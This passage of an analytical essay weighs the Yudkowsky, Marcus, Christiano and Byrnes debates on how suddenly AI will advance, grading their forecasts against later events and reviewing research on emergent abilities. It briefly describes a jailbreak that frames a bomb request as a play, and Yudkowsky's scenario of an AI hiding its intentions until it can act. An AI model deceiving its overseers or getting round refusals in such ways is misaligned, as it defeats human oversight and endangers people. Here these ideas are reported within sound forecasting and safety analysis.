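Marcus expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, in 10, 50 or 100 years, or possibly a thousand. Yudkowsky gave no date. He guessed that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world but said he didn't know. They came closest to a testable disagreement over hallucinations. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if some language models in 2025 had stopped making things up, and Marcus said he would be. Models were still making things up at the end of 2025, so Marcus judged that question better. But Yudkowsky's point was that curing hallucinations wouldn't stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

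Yudkowsky called extinction "a certainty on the present tech", allowing only for the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken. Marcus thought extinction unlikely, partly because it's hard to kill everybody when some people would be in Antarctica and people respond differently to the same disease. He was more worried about disasters such as an accidental nuclear war, caused by misinformation and by mediocre systems trusted with too much power.

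Still, they agreed on a lot. Both said that no existing technique could give a machine reliable values, and both thought AlphaGo was easier to control than GPT-4. When Aaronson said that Yudkowsky thought training on human ratings would only hide the problem in a powerful enough AI, Marcus sided with Yudkowsky. Marcus also said that "We don't have a plan" was the recent remark of Yudkowsky's that had resonated with him most. He accepted that humanity is doomed if it gets only one try and failure destroys all life on Earth.

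But Marcus didn't think we would get only one try. He didn't expect a "magical moment" when the singularity arrives, and he told Yudkowsky that it would probably be "not as dramatic and instantaneous as you think". This was the closest he came to saying whether progress would be sudden or continuous, and it puts him nearer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't need such a moment either. AI could improve along a continuum and still reach the point he had described in 2021, where a system can hide its intentions and wait. From then on, its makers could learn very little from its good behaviour. So Yudkowsky and Marcus would still have disagreed about retries even if they had agreed about speed. Marcus thought researchers could learn about deception from weaker systems and simulations, while Yudkowsky doubted that those lessons would carry over to a superintelligence.

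Yudkowsky and Marcus talked past each other about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give answers it normally refuses. GPT-4 might refuse to explain how to build a bomb but agree to help with a play in which a character builds one. Marcus said such cases showed that the model didn't really understand the rule, and that we have a problem if we can't fix even that. Yudkowsky expected later models to understand the rule fully. He worried instead that a model can know what its operators want without caring about it. He said a model that still falls for the trick is too stupid to cause extinction. Each new failure is thus another reason for Marcus to worry, while Yudkowsky can take it as a sign that the worst danger hasn't arrived yet.

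Marcus took a similar middle position when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Times Literary Supplement in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short notice of the review, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Marcus thought the truth lay somewhere between the views of the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called the book the most important of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Marcus calls the book deeply flawed but finds much in it instructive and worth heeding. In 2023 he had similarly found Yudkowsky's probabilities implausible but his question important.

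### Does a missing piece mean a long wait?

Some people argue that if language models lack something essential, general intelligence is far off. Others argue that it will arrive abruptly once somebody finds the missing piece. Both conclusions require further assumptions, and both could be true, because researchers might take thirty years to find the piece and then need only a month to make it work.

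To conclude that the wait will be long, you have to assume that the search will be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, challenges this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. Here it applies to the time since the last breakthrough of a given size. If that breakthrough came *a* years ago, one common version of the rule gives the probability that the next will come within *t* years as

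$$P(t) = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer came out in 2017, nine years earlier, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The post dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. According to the post, people who think language models will suffice expect to wait about that long anyway.

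The exact numbers are unreliable, since each rests on a single interval. They also depend on how long ago AI research went wrong. If the missing piece is as basic as neural networks themselves, which date from the 1950s, *a* is about 70 and the 25% point moves to more than twenty years. The next big breakthrough also might not be the one that general intelligence needs. But the post is right that "not with present methods" doesn't mean "not soon", and Marcus's own range, which starts at ten years, allows for this.

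### The overhang argument

To conclude that general intelligence will arrive suddenly, you have to assume more. The usual argument relies on an overhang of chips and data. Ruthenis expected a core of generality to benefit from one inside an existing model, but the argument also works for a method that somebody develops separately:

1. General intelligence depends on a piece that language models lack.
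2. The piece is small. Once somebody has the main idea, it takes little more work to build a system that outperforms people.
3. Until the piece is nearly complete, systems built around it do nothing that language models can't do better, so customers and investors ignore them.
4. Meanwhile, companies buy enormous numbers of chips and collect enormous amounts of data for their language models.
5. Whoever completes the piece can use those chips and that data immediately, on a much larger scale than the new method needs.
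6. AI therefore goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time, and no intermediate version has time to change the economy.

On this argument, both capability and impact jump discontinuously. To see what the hardware contributes, suppose the first complete version needs 100 units of computation to match a person. If the largest data centre can supply only one unit, developers will spend years closing the gap, and everybody can watch. If it can supply 10,000, the first serious training run can use 100 times the computation needed to match a person.

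The argument fails if the piece is twenty separate discoveries, each of which makes AI somewhat better. It also fails if the new method needs a different kind of chip, or years of experience in a robot body, because its developers would have to wait for those. And if a half-finished version is already useful, companies will sell it, and Christiano's argument about investment applies again.

### Byrnes: not language models, but still sudden

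Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Marcus that scaling language models won't be enough. He also expects a takeoff at least as sudden as the one Yudkowsky describes.

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, expected language models to level off before they transformed the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He writes that chess engines haven't levelled off, since each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but they aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter more. This claim is more careful but harder to test, because no rise in benchmark scores counts against it unless Byrnes says what the other things are. Elsewhere he gives one example, founding a company and growing it to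 $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

In the 2023 essay, Marcus was annoyed by people who treat doubts about language models as a reason not to worry about AI. He said he would worry slightly less if he thought language models were enough. He also read Yudkowsky as highly confident that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that the AI will be a language model.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the change to be sudden because he thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He offers the human cortex as proof. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Nobody knows how it works. The same cortex, in 8 billion copies, can learn industrial design or how to pilot a new robot without anybody re-engineering it. For readers who doubt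 that the cortex is so uniform, he points instead to the small size of the human genome and to the comparison with chimpanzees that Yudkowsky also uses.

He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. He also guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He says the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He expects it to last two years at most and says it could all happen in one training run. But he thinks general intelligence itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

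Byrnes thinks little work would remain after a brain-like AI's first impressive results. He says that language models gain their abilities quickly by imitating human text, but that imitation can take them only as far as what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, or the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language without a grammatical language to learn from. He thinks anything that could stop such an AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from reaching human level. It would also have to do things that language models can't before anybody paid it much attention. If its developers did get stuck, they could turn to about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

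Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized it, because an AI that is already excellent at AI research is past the critical stage. But he shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about the result. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough in alignment, such an AI would pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die.

Byrnes's view counts against proposals from both Yudkowsky and Marcus. On the podcast, Yudkowsky called for a treaty that puts AI chips in monitored data centres and bans training runs for models more powerful than GPT-4. The limit might fall as algorithms improved. But if a gaming card is enough, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, so Byrnes thinks monitoring data centres would help only a little. Marcus wanted researchers to spend less time on language models, and he advised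 young listeners to study neurosymbolic AI in the hope of representing human values explicitly. Byrnes thinks the most dangerous research is done by people trying to replace language models with something more powerful, often in the name of "robustness" or "controllability".

### The reply from the continuous view

The best reply is that although the final algorithm may need as little computation as Byrnes says, somebody will probably have a crude version first, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times as much. A company with a large data centre could run that version, though nobody could run it in a basement. The hardware overhang would then make the first version arrive earlier, and it could be weaker as a result. People would see an expensive AI that could do some human work years before anybody had a superintelligence that needed little computation. If researchers tripled the algorithm's efficiency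 every year, to pick an illustrative rate, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years.

Developers could also combine a half-finished method with a language model, which would supply language and general knowledge, so the new method might continue the existing trend. Astral Codex Ten similarly predicts that companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while scaling works. When it stops working, the post predicts, they will spend a few months trying the ideas they already have, and progress will resume at the same rate from where it left off. But the post also says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, which companies wouldn't need to do again. That is a reason to expect the next method to improve faster than the last one, and the post doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

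Evolution offers another reason to expect gradual progress. Natural selection mostly keeps changes that help straight away, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared. Researchers who rediscover those parts might also see a gain from each one. This is far from certain, because they may find the parts in a different order, and a part found early may be useless until the others are in place.

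Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases.

He does better when he asks what would slow the new method down. Anyone who expects a smooth rise has to name an obstacle that would keep the method impressive but short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Inefficiency could be that obstacle. An AI that needed a whole data centre to do the work of a few scientists would be impressive but still far from superintelligence. Byrnes expects researchers to find the easy improvements in efficiency early, while the method still looks irrelevant. That makes sense for a small group with a few chips, but a company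 that already owns the data centre has less reason to wait for those improvements before scaling up, especially if its rivals might scale up first.

How much warning the world gets depends largely on who is looking for the missing piece. If large companies try crude versions of many different methods, they will probably find it while it still works badly, and others will have some warning. If they ignore everything except language models for as long as scaling keeps producing gains, a small group could get most of the way to a working alternative without attracting attention. The search for an alternative would then be a neglected field, and Christiano himself expects jumps in such fields.

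## What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted, and what happened

Christiano thinks that crowded fields improve steadily and that jumps happen in neglected ones, so his view should yield forecasts. In the autumn of 2021 he pressed Yudkowsky to bet against some of them. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models two, five or ten years ahead, test scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. In the discussion recorded in Christiano and colleagues, they spent more than an hour on this without agreeing on a bet.

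### Why they could hardly find a bet

Yudkowsky felt confident only about what happens once takeoff is under way. He compared AI's rise to leaving the atmosphere, with turbulence at first and a clearer course higher up. For the years before takeoff, he mostly gave the answer he thought a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) would give. Christiano often did the same over short periods, and when both simply extended the trend of the previous three years, they had nothing to bet on.

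Payment was also a problem. If they had bet on whether economic growth would pass 10% a year before superintelligence, Christiano could have collected once it did. But if Yudkowsky was right, superintelligence would kill everyone at about the time he won, so he could not collect.

To get around this, Yudkowsky argued that if Christiano thought sudden breaks in trends were so rare, he should be willing to sell cheap insurance against them. Yudkowsky couldn't say which trend would break, just as he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015, so he wanted to bet on many trends at once. Christiano said that any way of counting the breaks would give them a bet. Yudkowsky then said he might not take such a bet himself, though other people might learn something from the odds. This is a pity, because counting breaks across many trends would have tested what they disagreed about.

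Yudkowsky claimed that events kept surprising people who reasoned like Christiano. This claim annoyed Christiano most, and he said Yudkowsky couldn't claim to have been surprised less often without saying in advance what he expected. Christiano was right, because someone who allows for almost anything is rarely shocked but also gives a low probability to whatever does happen.

In the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to talk loosely about the next few years and let somebody review what they had said later. Each also said what would make him suspect that the other was right. Yudkowsky named very large spending on a single AI project, or Tesla preparing to build a factory that could copy itself. Christiano named an AI industry that stayed small, or AI that looked very smart but added little value.

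Yudkowsky offered one general forecast, that the time AI takes to go from competent at a narrow task to better than the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen to bet until he and Yudkowsky found that he also expected this progress to take years rather than decades.

### AlphaGo surprised people before it left the trend

Christiano had already conceded that DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But neither man had a recorded forecast he could claim credit for. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed. He grew nervous as the match approached, though, and suggested that a friend buy his way out of a bet. When Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo's win, Christiano offered to search his old comments but didn't produce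 a forecast.

Christiano's figures show that progress in Go broke from its earlier trend with the later versions of AlphaGo, after the first had appeared. He measured strength in stones, each roughly one amateur rank. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computation during play, so the gain was close to the trend. The later versions gained about eight more stones in roughly two years. Yet Yudkowsky remembered the first AlphaGo as the bigger shock, because people expected such things by the time the later ones appeared.

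Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of strength at Go, and he thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap on any scale. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed difference in Elo points. People's surprise is still a poor measure of whether progress was discontinuous.

Christiano attributed the break to the move from lone programmers to a large laboratory. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that DeepMind's team was only medium-sized, with about 15 people and Google's chips. Companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no comparable team was building anything like AlphaGo. He thought general intelligence might arise the same way, from a strange prototype at the edge of an industry spending a trillion dollars on something else.

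Later work on Go supports part of each account. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) reported training KataGo with about a fiftieth of the computation that comparable methods needed. Strong Go programs therefore did not require a large laboratory for long, which suggests that the method mattered at least as much as the funding. But a large laboratory got there first with a program that used far more computation, and the more efficient one came later, which is the order Christiano would expect.

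### EfficientZero and the missing factor of 2,000

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because he considered this line of research the closest to general intelligence (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021).

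Dividing one number by the other gives a 2,000-fold improvement, but MuZero had also reached a higher score. A fair comparison would use the number of frames the older method needed to match EfficientZero's score, which Branwen estimated at about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements, so another fourfold improvement was hardly a break from the trend.

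He also doubted that anyone had been trying very hard. The best earlier result on this test came from a small academic group, and MuZero hadn't held the record even when it was published. EfficientZero combined MuZero's planning with a better way of predicting what would happen next in the game, which was similar to the academic group's method. Christiano said he would be surprised if DeepMind had seriously tried to solve the same problem and failed. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the idea before it focused on learning from little data, found no benefit and dropped the idea for a while. DeepMind published a similar result within days.

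Holden Karnofsky, who was following the discussion, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn his claim as soon as the estimate fell to a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have paused there, since a gain that size over two years is normal for software. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the outcome was more probable on Christiano's view than on his own. Both remained somewhat unsure of the number, because EfficientZero's first author had told Yudkowsky that the team had never measured it.

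Yudkowsky added that even in a world of sudden jumps, most weeks are uneventful. Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. This is a sensible way to compare their views, but it only works if somebody records the uneventful weeks.

The next notable gain on the same test looked ordinary. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron, Courville and colleagues, 2023) described a simpler method that passed human performance, largely because it could use bigger networks.

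A commenter raised a better objection to Christiano's view than EfficientZero itself by asking how to decide what counts as a field. Many people were working on balloons and airships when the Wright brothers flew, but few on heavier-than-air machines. After any jump, someone can say that the winning technology was a neglected field of its own. Christiano replied that he meant progress towards goals people obviously value, by whatever method. He said an uncrowded method rarely overtakes everything else at such a goal, because investors usually notice it while it is still worse than its rivals. He also said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero's methods proved crucial to making robots work, which hasn't happened.

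### Codex and the coding assistants

OpenAI released Codex, its model for writing computer code, in August 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, since earlier coding assistants were hardly useful. Christiano said Codex wasn't useful yet either, although it was "unquestionably a radically better tech demo".

Christiano roughly forecast that Codex's revenue might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He was half willing to bet that revenue would not follow Christiano's curve. They dropped the bet because they couldn't decide how to measure how jumpy progress was, and because revenue might be a poor measure of usefulness if competition kept prices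 low.

Christiano's curve was far too low. It starts at $10 million in 2022 and reaches $160 million in 2026. Nobody publishes total revenue from AI coding, but Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion, and programmers are among its main customers. If only a twentieth of that revenue came from coding, it would be over $3 billion, about 20 times the curve's figure for 2026.

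His forecast of gradually better assistants has held up much better. He expected the size of each improvement to depend on when companies released new products, and this has largely been the pattern. Use of the assistants has risen more abruptly. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A tool that needs constant correction is barely worth using, so a modest improvement can change how much work people hand over, as with the firm described earlier that checked every invoice.

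Cotra had asked whether coding models would double programmers' productivity before the end. The answer depends on the measure of productivity. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

### The Olympiad bet

They found only one numerical disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, secondary-school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano had competed in 2008. They made their forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano restated them the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

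Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and keep to the time limits. He put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions. Yudkowsky put "at least 16%" on gold, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't raise it.

They staked credibility instead of money. The score is the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

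$$\text{if an AI wins gold:}\quad \log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit to Yudkowsky}$$

$$\text{if none does:}\quad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits to Christiano}$$

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If there had been no gold, Christiano's weight would have grown to about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. That shift would have been smaller because both men considered no gold the more likely outcome. About eight such results would cancel one gold. Each man could also expect a small gain by his own probabilities, 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

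A reader objected that doubling the weight given to anyone's views was far too strong when neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had thought much about the question. Christiano agreed and moved that passage to a footnote.

He thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because it could get lucky. Some papers are easy, an AI would have four attempts, and computers can solve most geometry problems by brute calculation. A commenter who had helped to judge a similar contest pointed to 2015, when a specialised program might have solved five of the six problems without coming close to solving the last one. Other people were much more optimistic than either man. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the forecasting site Manifold stood at 58% soon after it opened, before one trader bet it down to 40%.

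### Gold in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony and Google the following Monday. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental language model had worked under the students' time limits, without tools or the internet, and written its proofs in ordinary language. The company also said it had not built the model specially for the contest. Google's Gemini used no tools either, but Willison notes that Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems.

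Both models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest. The year before, DeepMind had won silver with two custom systems, one of which solved problem 6, which only five students managed. That doesn't count against Christiano's 4%, because people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and three of the four solutions ran past the contest's time limit, taking up to three days. Also, under his rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. DeepMind's systems failed on problem 3.

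So Yudkowsky earned his bit. Christiano's other forecast also turned out as he expected, but he earns nothing for it because Yudkowsky never gave a number. Neither man seems to have formally declared the bet settled. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader thought the result was very close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet the letter of the terms, and another thought it qualified. The terms came from the IMO Grand Challenge, which asks for proofs a computer can check, whereas both companies' models wrote theirs in prose. This looks like a technicality, since the forecast was about whether an AI could do the math.

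### What a gold medal says about speed and shape

The result shows that AI got good at mathematics faster than Christiano thought likely. It is very weak evidence about whether progress was smooth, because steep but steady progress would have produced the same medal. Wei described the progress as a series of tests that take the best humans about 0.1 minutes, 1 minute, 10 minutes and finally 100 minutes per problem. If that is a fair picture, it looks more like a steep trend than a jump, although a company announcing a success may choose the tests that make its progress look most regular.

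DeepMind's own record also looks fairly continuous. Its score rose from four problems to five while it moved from specialised systems to a general language model. An AI that failed on the easiest problem one year and solved all six the next would have been closer to a jump.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) questions whether the medals are much evidence even of that year's progress. By its account, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With slightly different problems, the same models might have missed gold or scored full marks. Christiano had expected this kind of noise, and said in advance that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would move him less towards Yudkowsky's view.

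### Trillions of dollars

Christiano expected investment in AI to rise into the trillions ahead of profits, and thought revenues would probably reach the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment could grow like that only if there were a way to make huge profits from AI that regulators couldn't block, as there had been with Bitcoin.

A week later, Yudkowsky said that if spending on a particular project to build general intelligence passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. At $10 trillion, the evidence would favour Christiano by perhaps 20 to 1. Christiano's own estimate for the whole effort, including chips and data centres, was also about $10 trillion, but he gave it after seeing Yudkowsky guess that he would say something similar.

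Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Alphabet later raised its own plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026). That is about four times Yudkowsky's $50 billion, but it pays for search and cloud computing as well as AI, and Alphabet isn't a single project.

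Investment well exceeds revenue, as Christiano said it would. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Together with Anthropic's $65 billion, that makes about $105 billion, roughly a seventh of what the four companies planned to spend. The comparison is rough because those four companies also earn money from AI. Axios later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion.

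Spending has reached the high hundreds of billions, but revenue is still far short of trillions. Christiano's forecast hasn't fully come true, but it is much closer to doing so than Yudkowsky's model suggested. Companies found their market in ordinary software, which they could sell without regulatory permission. Spending rose 77% in a year, which is very fast but far smaller than the sudden leap that Christiano had said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

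### Growth and regulation

Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow institutions to keep AI from noticeably raising economic growth. World output has stayed on trend, growing at roughly 3% a year, as he predicted. This hardly counts against Christiano, who didn't expect AI to double output by 2026 either. The four companies' planned spending is only about 0.6% of world output, and Christiano thought the AI industry would reach 10 to 20% before AI took over its own improvement.

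It's also not clear that regulation keeps the effect small. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Regulators don't stop offices from using chatbots well. Slow adoption, or AI that isn't reliable enough yet, would explain these figures at least as well as regulation would.

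### Translation, driverless cars and Nvidia

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's middle forecast was real-time text translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual typist, and spoken translation that was slower and more expensive. He didn't expect ordinary video calls to include spoken translation. His forecast was close, as chatbots could translate text well by 2024 and Google began adding spoken translation to its video calls in May 2025. Yudkowsky also deserves credit for arguing that a model like GPT-3 must already understand language well enough to translate it, if someone could find a way to draw the ability out.

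Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having fully self-driving cars in 2024. He gave its rival Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of America's big cities if Tesla failed. Neither happened, as he had thought more likely in both cases.

Christiano was plainly wrong about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. He expected competitors to erode its large markup and its shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. Between that conversation and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year. One company has kept a large lead in a crowded and very profitable market, which counts against the view that competition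 closes such gaps. Yudkowsky can't take credit, because he said at the time that he had no competing prediction.

### Forecasts that cannot be graded yet

| Forecast | Whose | Where it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Neither has happened |
| 25% chance of four straight years of growth above 10% before 2045, because of automation | Christiano | No such year yet |
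| About $10 trillion spent on the whole effort to build transformative AI | Christiano | The four largest spenders account for about $1.1 trillion over 2025 and 2026 |
| Output stays near its trend until AI can bypass the human economy | Yudkowsky | True so far, but the test comes at the end |
| No AI passes a properly run Turing test until very late | Both | GPT-4.5 passed a weaker test |

Christiano and Yudkowsky had in mind a Turing test in which unusually skilled judges would try hard to catch the machine and learn from earlier rounds. They disagreed only about what would come first. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to happen before a machine passed the test, and Yudkowsky expected neither to happen before the end of the world.

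They also disagreed about what would fix GPT-3's failure to fully understand what was going on. Christiano expected more layers to be enough, perhaps with a different training goal, while Yudkowsky expected the fix to be a big architectural innovation. Today's models are still transformers, and developers did change the training goal when they began rewarding correct answers, which fits Christiano's forecast well. But when Christiano asked which changes would count as big, Yudkowsky said that letting a model read a hundred times more text at once would be "more of a game-changer". GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, and some current models take in a million. Yudkowsky withheld the innovations he actually had in mind, as he did with Ngo.

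## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

In 2021 Yudkowsky took the way many abilities had seemed to "click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence for his view. This was an impression that neither he nor Christiano had tested with measurements. Since then, other researchers have compared models of many sizes on the same tasks and looked inside small networks as they train.

### Abilities that small models lack

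In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Scores stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then climb well above it. The paper collects dozens of cases from published results. The table shows some of them, with the size at which each ability appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are language models from Google.

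| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (a test called MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from step-by-step working on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
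| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row suggests that the model sizes in the other rows are not fixed thresholds. Eight-digit sums are harder than five-digit ones, but a model with less than a four-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters did better at them by writing out its working, after extra training in doing so. Better training data may also let smaller models succeed. On 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model more than twice its size did not.

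GPT-3 failed the word-sense task even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM later managed the task with the same basic design and about eight times the training compute. Anyone who takes a failure at one size as a limit of the method, as Marcus did with GPT-2, could be making the same mistake. But Wei and colleagues don't conclude that scaling will bring every ability. Some tasks may be too far from anything in the training data, and an ability can appear and then level off before it is good enough to use.

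### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The error rate halves with each row, so progress is steady, and the number of correct steps rises gradually. The success rate on the whole task starts near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 problems, the model that gets 60% of steps right would more often than not get every problem wrong. Someone who saw only whole-task scores would think the model had suddenly learned how to do the task.

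Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many emergent abilities come about in this way. They start from the scaling laws. If L(N) is the loss per token of a model with N parameters, the model gives the right token a probability of about e^(−L(N)). For an answer k tokens long, the chance of getting every token right is then about

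$$p^{k} = e^{-k\,L(N)}$$

A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a steep rise in accuracy when k is large. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they aren't really, but its curves look much like the published ones.

They tested this on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, adding or deleting, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then counted only perfect answers again but set many more problems, and even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Four sizes are rather few for a claim about smoothness, though. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and these data don't show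 what happens in between.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model takes only one step. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That probability can rise gradually for a long time without changing the score, until it exceeds the probability of every other option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the squared gap between 1 and the probability it gave to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

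They also report that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list of BIG-bench results appeared under two scores, multiple-choice marks and exact text matches. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two scores, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. The rescoring is more convincing, and so is their experiment with image networks. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted an image as correctly reproduced only if the error fell below a cutoff.

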